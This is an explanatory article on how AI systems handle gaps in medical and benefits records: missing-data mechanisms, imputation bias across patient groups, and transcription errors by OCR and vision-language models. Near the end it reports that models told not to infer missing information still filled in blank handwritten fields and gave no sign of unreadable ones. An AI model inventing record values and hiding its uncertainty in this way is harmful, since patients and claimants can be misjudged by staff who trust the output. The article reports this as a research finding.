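# How AI systems should behave when records are incomplete or on paper

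## What makes a record incomplete, and what can an AI system do about it?

Clinics and government offices use AI systems to read files and make or suggest decisions, such as whether a patient can safely go home or whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. The files are often incomplete. A test result may be missing, another office may hold the payslips, or the only account of someone's medical history may be a handwritten page. A *gap* is a fact that matters to a decision but that the system cannot find or read in the record. A nurse or clerk who notices a gap can phone someone to ask about it, but a program will by default produce some output from whatever it receives, so its designers have to decide in advance how it should handle gaps.

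### One file, several kinds of gap

Take an invented but ordinary file. A 67-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The typed note gives her pulse, her blood pressure and the reading of her electrocardiogram. It contains no result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Her history is a scan of a handwritten page from her family doctor. An AI system has to estimate how likely it is that she is having a heart attack, and quite different things may have gone wrong with the file:

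- Never measured: nobody drew blood, perhaps because she looked well.
- Measured but not recorded: the laboratory phoned the result through and nobody typed it in.
- Recorded elsewhere: another hospital tested her that morning and the result sits in its system.
- Illegible: the handwritten page has a word after "allergic to" that nobody can make out.
- Wrongly transcribed: the page has "no previous MI" (no earlier heart attack) and the software dropped the "no".
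- Not applicable: the box for weeks of pregnancy is empty, as it should be.

A benefits file can have gaps and errors for the same reasons. The office may never have asked about savings, a clerk may have asked by phone and not recorded the answer, or the tax authority may hold the figure. The scanner may fail to read the claimant's handwriting, or may read £1,100 as £7,100. The partner's income field may be blank because the claimant is single.

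Strictly, the pregnancy box is not a gap, since no fact is missing. With the transcription error, the true fact is missing from the typed record, but a check for empty fields won't catch this because the field is filled in.

Two kinds of software can transcribe paper records. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into machine-readable text. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can use what it has learned about language when it transcribes a page. This knowledge lets the model infer the most plausible term from the surrounding words when a character is illegible, as Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*. Such inference helps with common words but is hazardous for doses and dates, because a plausible guess looks the same in the output as a correct reading.

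### What an empty field means

A finding is *absent* if the record states that it is not there ("no diabetes") and *unknown* if the record contains nothing either way. By these definitions, diabetes is unknown if the handwritten page doesn't mention it, but many people who leave a field empty mean that the finding is absent.

Nurses in some hospitals deliberately leave normal findings out of the record. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Who decides the use of charting by exception?* explains that under this method, "charting by exception", a nurse documents only findings or care outside the expected norms. The college, which regulates nurses in the province, adds that the employer should have policies defining what "normal" is. Without those policies, a missing entry is hard to interpret even for a colleague. NSO's *Charting by exception*, written for nurses worried about lawsuits, says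 that virtually every facility that uses the method does so differently. It also warns that a plaintiff's lawyer will apply the opposite convention in court, "not charted, not done". A blank line about a patient's breathing can therefore mean that the breathing was normal, that nobody checked, or nothing at all, depending on the ward and on who is reading. Some scoring tools treat an unmentioned finding as absent or normal (the missing-equals-normal convention).

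*Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* (Grzenda and Widge, 2023) asks whether a missing diagnosis means that the patient had no disorder or that they got care elsewhere during the months in question. In the paper's example, a researcher who wants to know whether a patient used cannabis while taking an antidepressant could look for a diagnostic code, search the notes for a statement that the patient confirmed or denied it, or check urine tests. Only a recorded denial or a negative test is good evidence that the patient didn't use it. A missing code is weak evidence at best, though studies often treat it as a "no".

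A form can also create blanks by design. Many questionnaires skip questions that an earlier answer has made irrelevant. A program that fills every blank with an estimated score, a step called *imputation*, will add made-up answers to those skipped questions.

### Codes for the reason, and what paper does to them

One solution, used in health-data standards, is to record why a value is missing. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data from the standards body HL7, has a list of fifteen codes for this, called *DataAbsentReason*. Four of them are kinds of "unknown": the source was asked but does not know, the source was asked and declined to answer, nobody asked, and the value is not known yet but may be soon. Others cover information withheld for privacy ("masked"), tests that nobody performed, and source systems that had no place for the item. HL7 cautions that using "masked"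 can itself breach confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that sensitive information exists.

The codes fit the chest-pain file only in part:

| What went wrong | Nearest FHIR code | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Never measured | not-performed, or not-asked for a question | Well |
| Measured but not recorded | unknown | Loosely; the code does not show that a result once existed |
| Recorded elsewhere | masked, or temp-unknown | Only if privacy rules block access or the result is on its way |
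| Illegible | error | Loosely; the code covers any system or workflow fault |
| Wrongly transcribed | none | The field holds a value, so nothing prompts a code |
| Not applicable | not-applicable | Well |

A code also helps only if someone enters it, and on paper people use whatever marks they like. Pather and colleagues tested AI models on 49 real handwritten maternity records from South Africa. Staff there write "NAD" for "no abnormalities detected", "?" for unknown and a small "o" for no. Some write "No" beside a condition when they should have left its checkbox blank. For some items they use numbers the form does not define, with 1 for a user, 2 for a former user and 3 for a non-user. The form has three spaces for repeat HIV tests, but recent guidelines call for monthly testing, which can mean as many as eight. Careful staff squeeze the extra results into the margins.

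Much of the meaning is therefore on the page, but in local shorthand and conventions. To recover it, the researchers wrote sixteen rules into the models' instructions, covering matters such as abbreviations, checkbox habits and dates. The rules did not solve the problem of unreadable fields. The output template let a model enter HIV status as unknown, positive or negative, but had no value for an entry that could not be read. Pather and colleagues report that when the models could not interpret a field, they returned a blank, the closest plausible alternative or an invention instead of flagging it. Even a blank, the most cautious of these, loses information, because it looks the same as a field the midwife never filled in.

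### How much of the record is still on paper

Nearly all American hospitals (99%) have a certified electronic record system, but paper still moves between them. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports official survey figures showing that 73% of hospitals sent patient information by mail or fax at least sometimes in 2025, and 80% received it that way, compared with 71% and 76% in 2018. Over the same period, the share sending it through national electronic networks rose from 35% to 75%, so electronic exchange seems to have grown without replacing mail and fax.

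Smaller and poorer institutions keep more paper. The federal data brief *Electronic Health Record Adoption and Exchange Capabilities* (2026) found that, of about 21,000 American facilities that treat addiction and mental illness, 68% used only electronic records in 2024, 25% used both electronic and paper charts, and 7% had no electronic system. Among facilities run by state governments, 51% used both. In low- and middle-income countries, primary care relies heavily on manual data collection and paper reports, according to the health organisation PATH.

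An NHS trust, the body that runs hospitals in England, can have an electronic patient record and still write by hand in some departments. In *Digitising the frontline*, NHS England expected 95% of trusts to have implemented or upgraded an electronic record by March 2026. But freedom-of-information replies reported in BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis*, published that August, show that 145 of 184 trusts (79%) still used pen and paper for clinical notes to some extent. The 79% figure matters more to anyone deploying an AI system. The replies also show that 49 of the 156 trusts that named their software run two or more record systems, so a result "recorded elsewhere" may be in another system in the same building.

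Government offices are no further along in replacing paper. The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), found that 47% of central government services have no digital option. The driver licensing agency processes around 45,000 letters a day, and the environment department runs more than 500 services on paper forms. Even online services can involve copying by hand. People can apply for Pension Credit on a website, but caseworkers then retype the application into several older systems and may introduce an error each time.

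The US tax agency, the IRS, receives about 90 million documents a year and holds an estimated 1 billion pages of historical files, according to *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026), an audit by its inspector general, TIGTA. By May 2025, contractors had scanned only 5% of the 9.8 million returns on the main paper forms from that filing season. Scanning has since sped up. *2026 Filing Season* (2026), by the congressional audit office, GAO, reports that vendors scanned nearly all of the 3.7 million business returns the IRS sent them. It counts 8.9 million paper returns in the 2026 season, about 5% of all returns.

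### Why the fact is missing

How much damage gaps do across many files depends on whether the people with gaps differ from the people without them, so knowing the kind of gap is not enough to judge it. Statisticians call the pattern of which facts are missing, for whom and why, *missingness*, and they still classify it using a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines the scheme's three mechanisms in plain terms. In the notation used here, *R* is the pattern of missing entries, *Y*obs is the values in the record, and *Y*mis is the values that are missing from it.

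Data are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of a gap: P(*R* | *Y*obs, *Y*mis) = P(*R*). For example, a laboratory analyser breaks down one afternoon and loses the troponin results of whichever patients were being tested, or a scanner in a benefits office jams and skips a few pages.

Data are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap is the same only within groups defined by the recorded data: P(*R* | *Y*obs, *Y*mis) = P(*R* | *Y*obs). The name is misleading because the gaps are not random overall. For example, doctors may order troponin tests less often for patients under 40, but the record includes age, and patients of the same age are equally likely to go untested. Similarly, claimants who apply by post may leave the income box empty more often than those who apply online, where the form requires an answer, but the file shows how each person applied, and all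 postal claimants are equally likely to leave the box empty.

Data are *missing not at random* if, even after accounting for what the record contains, the chance of a gap depends on something outside it, often the missing value itself. For example, a doctor might skip a troponin test because the patient looks well, but not record that impression. Untested patients then have lower troponin than their records would suggest. Similarly, a claimant might leave the income box empty because their cash earnings are irregular, so the claimants with missing incomes have more irregular earnings than their records would suggest.

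If the doctor writes "looks well, no troponin sent", and that was the whole reason, the gap becomes missing at random because the record now contains the reason. It is usually impossible to tell from the recorded data alone which mechanism caused a gap, because the values needed to tell are missing. Van Buuren suggests finding out more about the causes of the gaps, or running what-if analyses to see how much the results change under different assumptions. Most simple fixes are safe only if the gaps are completely random, which is often unrealistic.

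Rubin's scheme is about inference from many cases, and it is of limited help with a single one. If the analyser broke down, a hospital can estimate its average troponin level from the remaining patients, but the woman with chest pain still has no result.

### What the system can do

Faced with her file, a system has four options, and each does harm in the wrong place.

An AI system is right to answer from an incomplete record if the decision is *determinable*, meaning that it comes out the same whatever the missing facts turn out to be. If a patient's electrocardiogram already shows a major heart attack, she needs urgent treatment whatever her troponin result. Otherwise a definite answer is *premature*. A patient could be sent home with a heart attack, or a claimant could lose a benefit over a document that another office holds, and the people who act on the answer would have no reason to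 check it.

It can answer and *flag* which facts were missing or unreadable. The work can then continue, and the reader knows where to look. But a flag under a confident answer is easy to ignore, and if the system flags every trivial blank, users will learn to ignore all its flags.

An AI system can seek missing information by ordering a test, requesting an outside record, or writing to the claimant. Asking for a fact that would not change the decision wastes time and considerable effort. Patel and colleagues found that 30% of American family doctors who were satisfied with how their record software supports obtaining outside information still reported substantial effort in getting it, compared with 55% of those who were dissatisfied. A claimant who receives one more letter asking for one more document may give up.

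Or it can *hand over*, passing the case to a person instead of answering. If it does this too often, people are harmed by waiting instead. The American tax agency took 30 days on average to process individual paper returns in the 2026 season, against a policy of 13 working days. GAO traces the delay to unavailable processing systems and an 18% fall in staff. The person who receives the case also gets the same incomplete file, so a handover helps little without a note of what is missing.

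Many systems would choose among these options by their own confidence, answering when it is above some threshold and handing the case over when it is below. This works only with good *calibration*, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, if a system gives each patient in a group a 10% chance of having a heart attack, about one in ten of them should be having one.

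Britain's benefits department, DWP, already uses a tool to flag certain letters and hand them to staff. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a DWP transparency record from November 2025, describes how the tool reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day, some handwritten, and lists people who may be at risk, for example of suicide or domestic abuse. Staff open the original scan and decide whether to step in, and the tool plays no part in decisions about entitlement. A false alarm takes staff a few minutes to read. A miss is harder to catch, because a letter the tool doesn't pick out gets a routine label such as "change of address" and goes on to ordinary casework. DWP describes daily manual checks of the tool's output but publishes no figure for how many letters from people at risk it misses.

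## How do gaps in patient records bias predictions?

Medical prediction models learn from old patient records, in which data are rarely missing by chance. For example, a doctor may have skipped a troponin test because the patient looked well. Such missingness is *informative*, meaning that it is related to the outcome the model predicts. This can improve the model's predictions, but only as long as data keep going missing for the same reasons. Hospitals may also test some groups of patients less than others, which can cause a model to miss more of the illness in those groups.

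### A test order is evidence in itself

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, of whom 100 are having a heart attack. Doctors order a troponin test for the patients they are worried about, who include 80 of the 100 with a heart attack and 180 of the 900 without one. Of the 260 patients with a test order, 80 (31%) are having a heart attack, compared with 20 (2.7%) of the 740 without an order. A model trained on these records can separate high-risk from low-risk patients from the orders alone, without using any troponin results. In effect, it has learned from whatever the doctors noticed, such as sweating or a grey face, even if nobody wrote that down.

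The model would overestimate risk if it were moved to a hospital that tests everyone with chest pain, where an order carries no information. If the patients are otherwise the same, 10% of them are having a heart attack, but a model that relies on the order alone will put their risk at 31%. At a clinic with no laboratory, nobody has an order, so the model will put everyone's risk at 2.7% when it is really 10%. This underestimate is the more dangerous error. A real model would also use other facts, which would reduce both errors but not remove them.

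The best-known evidence that test orders carry this much information comes from Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018). In *Biases in electronic health record data*, they studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in a single year, 2005–06. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared three-year survival between patients with and without the test in their record, whatever the result. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found a statistically significant difference for 233 of the tests (86%).

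They then compared each test's result with its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same kind. Timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either one improved predictions. For example, 85.4% of patients with a *normal* white blood cell count from a test at 4 am survived three years, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who seem well. Early-morning tests are mostly for patients already in a hospital bed, which explained part of the difference but not all of it.

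Whether a test order is a bad sign depends on the test. For 211 of the 233 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die than those who did not. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol. A missing blood-gas result is therefore reassuring on average, while a missing cholesterol result is a slightly bad sign, perhaps because people without one are less likely to go for check-ups. A program that treats every missing result as normal will wrongly treat a missing cholesterol result as a good sign.

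Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, each using one kind of test, so their comparison does not show that the timing of tests would predict better than their results in a full model. They also warn that a model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals it came from, and that it would need updating as practice changed.

In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to how a hospital might use such a model. They used the intensive-care records of 23,426 patients at one Boston hospital, from 2001 to 2012, to predict who would die in the next 12 hours. One model used clinical values such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Another used only how often staff took each measurement and for how many hours they recorded none. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks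 a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen patient who survives (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model using clinical values scored 0.85, and the model using only measurement patterns scored 0.76.

Using both the values and the patterns gave 0.86, which was not significantly better than the values alone. So the patterns contained a lot of information, but the values contained most of it too. In intensive care, where staff measure everyone often, designers could probably leave the patterns out and lose little accuracy. The trade-off may be different in a clinic that sees most patients twice a year.

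### One rule, two groups

Gaps can also cause bias when doctors' decisions to test are unrelated to how ill the patient is. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a raised level of some substance in the blood that calls for treatment. Doctors test 90% of one group and 60% of the other, regardless of illness, perhaps because of differences in distance to the laboratory, insurance or working hours. The software fills in "normal" for untested patients.

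| | Group tested more | Group tested less |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a raised value | 200 | 200 |
| Patients tested | 900 | 600 |
| Raised values found | 180 | 120 |
| Raised values missed | 20 | 80 |

The model misses 20 patients in one group and 80 in the other, less-tested group, although the groups are equally ill and the model applies the same rule to both. Its overall accuracy looks fine because it is right about 1,900 of the 2,000 patients, or 95%. The records also make the less-tested group look healthier, since 12% of its patients are known to have a raised value, compared with 18% in the other group. A manager who plans services from these records would therefore send the less-tested group less money.

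An ordinary audit could easily miss the model's errors. If the auditors compare its output with the recorded test results, they will find none, because the model was wrong only about patients with no recorded result.

Better statistics only partly solve the problem. Suppose the designers stop filling in "normal" and the model learns from follow-up data that 20% of untested patients have a raised value. This improves calibration, and the figure is correct for both groups. But the model gives all 400 untested patients in the less-tested group the same 20% risk because it has no data to distinguish them. If the hospital follows up everyone with a risk above 10%, it will call in all 400, including 320 who don't have a raised value, while a 30% threshold would miss the same 80 people as before.

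Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) note in *Potential source of bias in AI models* that filling gaps with normal values is common. They also cite a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 prediction tools based on electronic records did not account for missing data.

### Do hospitals measure some groups less?

The difference between 90% and 60% in the example is large. Three studies have looked for such differences in intensive care, all using records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which, unusually, are open to researchers.

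Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, counted laboratory orders on the first day for 36,296 patients. Black patients averaged 5.24 orders, against 5.86 for other patients; women averaged 5.54, against 6.03 for men; and publicly insured patients averaged 5.67, against 6.11 for privately insured patients. These are raw averages, so how ill the patients were may explain some of the differences. The number of different tests was about 41 of a possible 67 in every group. A check for empty fields would therefore find the groups' records equally complete, even though the values were less up to date in the groups with fewer orders.

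Shi and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness and other patient characteristics. In the first 24 hours, staff recorded blood pressure 34.2 times for White patients, 32.8 times for Black patients and 32.4 times for Hispanic patients. The difference was larger for temperature, with 11.7 readings for White patients and 9.7 for Black patients. They found no consistent racial difference in laboratory tests. Patients over 65 had more temperature readings than young adults but fewer laboratory tests. The severity scores come from the same records, which is hard to avoid in this kind of study, so if staff measure a patient less, the score may understate how ill that patient is.

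Pradhan and colleagues studied blood lactate testing, which guidelines recommend for sepsis, in 15,601 intensive-care patients with this life-threatening reaction to infection. Black patients had slightly higher odds of a lactate test on the first day than White patients (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). The odds did not differ clearly between Asian or Hispanic patients and White patients, or between patients with limited English and fluent speakers. Over the whole stay, women had about 6% fewer lactate tests than men, and privately insured patients had about 7% more than others.

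So within one hospital the differences are mostly small, and their direction depends on the measurement. This is somewhat reassuring about intensive care, where all patients are monitored closely and many tests follow guidelines. It is weak evidence about other settings, where patients first have to get an appointment, take time off work and turn up.

Records are also less complete when patients use several hospitals, because each hospital holds only part of their history. *Equiflow* (2026), which presents software for tracking whom a study leaves out, points out that people with lower incomes or greater social needs are more likely to go to several places for care. Such a patient may have had every test the doctors wanted, but a model that uses one hospital's records will be missing the results from the others.

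### Do thinner records lead to worse predictions?

*Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), a review of attempts to reduce bias, describes a study in which children with asthma from poorer families had less complete records and less accurate predictions. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota tested two models, both simple by current standards, that predict whether a child's asthma will flare up within a year. They estimated each family's socioeconomic status with an index based on its housing. They compared groups by *balanced error rate*, the average of the share of flare-ups the model missed and the share of children without a flare-up whom it wrongly flagged. For one model, this rate was 1.35 times as high among children in the lowest quarter of the index as among the rest, and for the other it was 1.25 times as high. In the training data, asthma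 severity was missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others.

The ratio of 1.35 is based on very few children. The test data included only 15 from the lowest quarter, and 8 of them had a flare-up. The model predicted 3 of those 8 flare-ups, compared with 17 of 29 among the other children. If it had predicted one more of the 8, the ratio would have been about 1.2. The researchers did not fill in the missing facts and run the models again, so they could not tell how much of the difference the gaps had caused.

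A later study with the same housing index, *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), suggests another possible cause. It reports on models that predict dementia in two sets of patients, one from a research project and one from ordinary care. The balanced error rate was higher for people of lower status, except for one type of model in the ordinary-care data. But both sets included far more people of higher status, so the models had fewer patients of lower status to learn from. That would probably make predictions for them worse even if every record were complete.

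Researchers can isolate the effect of gaps by deleting parts of fairly complete records and measuring how much worse the predictions get. The deletions have to resemble real gaps, which come in clusters because a patient who misses an appointment also misses the tests, diagnoses and prescriptions that would have followed. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a method that Getzen, Ungar and colleagues published in 2023 to account for these dependencies. According to the institute, this gives a more accurate picture of how unequally incomplete records affect patients.

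Disadvantaged patients do not always get worse predictions. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained four kinds of model on the records of 9,554 children in the Philadelphia area to identify which of them had become obese. They expected the models to do worse for disadvantaged children, but the models did better. Depending on the model, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.79 for Black children and 0.74 to 0.76 for White children. It was 0.79 to 0.80 for children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 0.74 to 0.76 for the rest.

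Their explanation is convincing, though limited. An earlier asthma diagnosis was among the strongest predictors in all four models, and it was much more common among the Black children, who made up 25% of the children in the study but 49% of those with the diagnosis. The models therefore had more useful information about them. How accurate predictions are for a group depends on whether its records contain the facts that matter for that prediction, and a general shortage of data may matter less.

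We can learn little from the study about children with large gaps in their records, however, because most of them were not in it. Campbell and colleagues began with 49,694 pairs of children, each matching a child who became obese with one who did not. They kept only the 4,843 pairs in which both children had suitable weight measurements at two consecutive visits. Some of the excluded children had measurements that did not fit the definitions, but any child who was not weighed at one of the visits was also excluded. Researchers often drop patients with missing data in this way, which can hide the problem they are looking for.

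The models did worst for children whose race was unknown, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73. Missing race data also makes it harder to check a model for unequal performance, because the check requires knowing each patient's group. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* (2026) found that race and ethnicity were often missing from the records of children with staphylococcal infections, and that the children without this information differed significantly from those with it. A hospital that leaves such patients out of its fairness check may be leaving out the ones for whom the model works worst.

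### Ways of handling a missing value

When staff measure something repeatedly, a simple way to fill gaps is to carry the last value forward. If a patient's potassium was normal at 6 am and there is no later result, the model uses the 6 am figure. This is sensible for things that change slowly, like height, but risky for things that change quickly. Patients whom staff measure less often will have older values on average. Jeanselme and colleagues used a mild form of this method, taking the latest value of each test within the first 24 hours. Because staff ordered fewer tests for Black, female and publicly insured patients, the model would have used older values for them on average.

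*Multiple imputation* estimates missing values from the rest of the record. In the usual version, known as MICE, the program first fills every gap with a rough guess such as the median. It then takes one variable at a time, predicts it from all the others, and replaces the guesses with values drawn from that prediction. Several rounds of this produce one completed data set. The program repeats the whole process, say ten times. The ten data sets differ because the draws are partly random, and the differences reflect how uncertain the missing values are.

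Statisticians developed multiple imputation mainly for estimating relationships, which it does very well. Researchers studying how much high blood pressure adds to the risk of a stroke, for example, want the answer they would have got with everyone's blood pressure on record. Multiple imputation can give them that answer if the data are "missing at random", which in statistics means that the recorded facts account for the pattern of gaps. The researchers must include the outcome, in this case whether each patient had a stroke, among the facts used to fill the gaps. Otherwise the filled-in blood pressures will be too weakly related to strokes.

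When a program predicts a stroke, however, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the program cannot use it to fill the gap. Write *D* for the outcome and, as before, *Y*obs for the recorded values and *R* for the pattern of gaps. The doctor wants P(*D* | *Y*obs, *R*), the risk for patients with these recorded values *and* these gaps, not the risk if the record were complete. A method that ignores the pattern estimates P(*D* | *Y*obs) instead. The two can differ greatly when missingness is informative. In the chest-pain example, with no other facts in the record, the risk for a patient without a test order is 2.7% if the model uses the pattern and 10% if it does not. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Sperrin and colleagues that argues for treating missing data differently in prediction and in research on causes.

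The simplest way to use the pattern of missing values is to add a *missingness indicator*, a column containing 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. In research on causes, this can badly distort the result because it groups together all the patients whose blood pressure, for example, nobody measured, so the researchers can no longer compare people with similar blood pressure. This isn't a problem in itself for prediction, because the predictions only have to be right on average for patients with the same recorded facts and the same gaps.

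But that is true only while a missing result means what it did when the model was trained. If a hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, runs short of test kits, or changes its software so that a standard set of tests is ordered automatically, the indicator still has the weight the model learned under the old practice. Using the model could also change the practice. If staff come to trust its low scores, they may order fewer tests, and a missing result will no longer mean that a doctor examined the patient and wasn't worried.

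A missing test can also mean different things for different groups at the same time. If doctors skip the test for well-insured patients who look healthy, and other patients go without it because they cannot afford it, the same missing-test indicator covers both. Unless the model has further information, its interpretation of the indicator will depend mostly on the larger group.

Jeanselme and colleagues used the intensive-care records described above to compare four ways of handling gaps. For each one, they trained a logistic regression, a simple, standard statistical model, to predict whether patients would die within a week of the first day.

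| Method | What it does with a gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Fills in the median of all patients | 0.748 |
| MICE | Estimates the value from the patient's other results | 0.742 |
| Group MICE | Does the same, but also uses group membership, such as ethnicity | 0.738 |
| Group MICE with indicators | Adds a column showing which values were missing | 0.786 |

The indicators clearly helped overall, as one would expect where doctors monitor sicker patients more closely. The other three methods had nearly the same AUC, so a designer choosing among them by that measure would have no reason to prefer one.

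However, the choice of method matters a great deal to some patients. The researchers imagined a hospital that could give extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Compared with MICE, Group MICE would halve the priority that Black patients received. The model missed high-risk Black patients more often than other high-risk patients, and Group MICE would double that gap. Yet by the same measure, Group MICE was the fairest method between men and women, so no method was best for every group.

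Statisticians commonly recommend adding facts such as group membership to the imputation to make the missing-at-random assumption more plausible. In simulations, where the researchers knew why each value was missing, this advice worked in some cases and failed in others. Group MICE was fairer than MICE if the disadvantaged group had less access to care, but less fair if doctors followed testing guidelines written for the majority. Adding indicators for missing values helped if doctors recorded a value only when they expected it to be abnormal, but did harm if the gaps came from poor access. The disadvantaged group had only about 100 members among 10,100 simulated patients, so the exact sizes of these effects are a poor guide to any real hospital. But the pattern fits the idea that one has to know why values are missing before choosing a method.

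Indicators also did badly on fairness in a real case. Teeple (2023), in *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, tried several ways of handling missing data in a model that identifies patients for palliative care. None of them removed the existing disparities between Black and white patients in the model's predictions. The indicator method produced the largest disparities, which would have directed more palliative care to white patients. The result comes from a single site, but together with the intensive-care figures it is a reason not to choose a method by its overall score alone.

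Some models can handle missing values without filling them in first. Certain decision-tree programs, for example, learn which branch a patient should follow when a value is missing. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts survival without imputation, and tests it partly on simulated patients in whom hidden factors such as general health affected both the outcome and the completeness of the record. Such models avoid invented values, but if they learn from which values are missing, as the decision trees do, they depend on local testing habits just as models with missing-value indicators do.

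Because no one can tell from the data alone which method is right, Jeanselme and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting the results for each group separately. They also advise finding out how the gaps arose, which in practice means talking to the people who order the tests and fill in the forms.

Sometimes the missing value is already in the record, but in a form the model cannot use. The 2025 review of bias reduction describes a project that used software to extract vital signs from doctors' free-text notes and reduced the number of missing vital signs by 31%. This method requires no assumption about why a field is blank, but the software can misread notes and can recover only what somebody measured and wrote down.

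## What do AI systems get wrong when they read paper records?

Software that transcribes paper records can misread characters, skip lines, correct the writer's mistakes, and fill in boxes that are blank or illegible. Vision-language models now make fewer errors than traditional OCR on many difficult pages. Their errors are harder to notice, though, because they are often real words and plausible numbers, and the usual accuracy measures count them no more heavily than harmless typos.

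### Matching shapes or predicting text

A traditional OCR program finds the lines of text on a page and identifies each character by its shape. Its mistakes tend to be obvious to a reader. If the print is faint, for example, it may turn "medication" into "rnedication". A misread shape can also produce a real word, as when "clear" becomes "dear", but only by chance.

A vision-language model divides the image into small patches, converts them into numbers and passes these to a language model, which writes the transcript a piece at a time. Pather and colleagues explain that each piece depends on both the image and the text already written. If a crease runs through the name of a drug, the model can therefore write the correctly spelled name of a different drug.

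This use of context helps a lot with bad images. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2025) compared eight systems on 60 printed ultrasound reports from India. Staff had photographed the reports with their phones, and many of the photographs were blurred, tilted or in shadow. Three vision-language models small enough to run on a clinic's own computers got 3–4% of characters wrong, compared with 10–19% for the five OCR systems. They also copied 93–95% of the numbers exactly, compared with 67–88% for the OCR systems. Even the best model still got one number in twenty wrong, in reports that doctors use to follow a pregnancy.

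A traditional text-recognition program can read more accurately than a vision-language model if it was trained on similar documents. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. Kraken, a traditional program trained on similar books, had the lowest median error rate in Arabic (3.1% of characters, against 10.5% for the best vision-language model) and tied for the lowest in Greek. Tesseract, a traditional program trained mainly on modern or synthetic print, had the highest error rate in Arabic, at 24.6%. An office that handles thousands of copies of the same form might therefore do better with a program trained on that form than with a general-purpose model.

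### What an error rate leaves out

Researchers usually score a transcript by comparing it with the true text. The *character error rate* (CER) is the number of characters one would have to substitute (*S*), delete (*D*) or insert (*I*) to correct the transcript, divided by the number of characters in the true text (*N*):

CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The *word error rate* (WER) is the same calculation with whole words. Both rates count every error equally. Suppose a page has 1,000 characters and the software reads "0.5 mg" as "5 mg". Two characters are missing, so the character error rate is 0.2%, but the dose is now ten times too high. If the software instead got the dose right and misspelled twenty ordinary words by one letter each, the error rate would be 2%, ten times as high, but a nurse could read the page without any trouble. In the chest-pain file, dropping the "no" from "no previous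 MI" would add 0.3% on a page of that length, counting the space.

The scoring method can also hide errors. Before calculating error rates, Neveditsin and colleagues removed the punctuation from both texts, which avoids penalising trivial differences. But this also removes decimal points, so a transcript with "15 mm" in place of "1.5 mm" would count as perfect. They caught such errors by scoring the numbers separately, using the original text.

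A system's typical error rate doesn't show how badly it does on its worst pages. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional program. But Qwen's mean was 11.2%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.2%, because it failed badly on a small number of pages. Vision-language models sometimes left out large parts of a page, or got stuck repeating the same characters, often after a long row of dots. The repetition is a worry for anyone transcribing forms, since many forms have dotted lines for people to write on.

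Pages with low error rates also contained serious errors. The models sometimes replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the original was easy to read. In lists of names, they added people who were not on the page. These errors barely affect the error rate, but they matter because historians and human rights investigators use the archive to establish what happened to particular people.

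### Forty-nine maternity records

The South African maternity records that Pather and colleagues used are harder to read, because they are handwritten and full of local shorthand. The researchers first tried 17 models on four made-up forms, then ran nine of them on 49 real ones. Results for five of the nine show the range:

| Model | Fields correct | Fields correct, leaving out blank ones | Blank fields filled in |
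|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 57% | 31% | 17% |

The accuracy figures are medians across the forms. Many fields on a typical form are blank, and a model gets credit for each one it leaves blank, so the second column is a better guide to how well it reads handwriting. The last column is more troubling because the models were told not to infer missing information, yet they would have filled in between 6 and 23 fields on a form with 100 blank ones. They also gave no sign when they could not read a field, as described in the first section.

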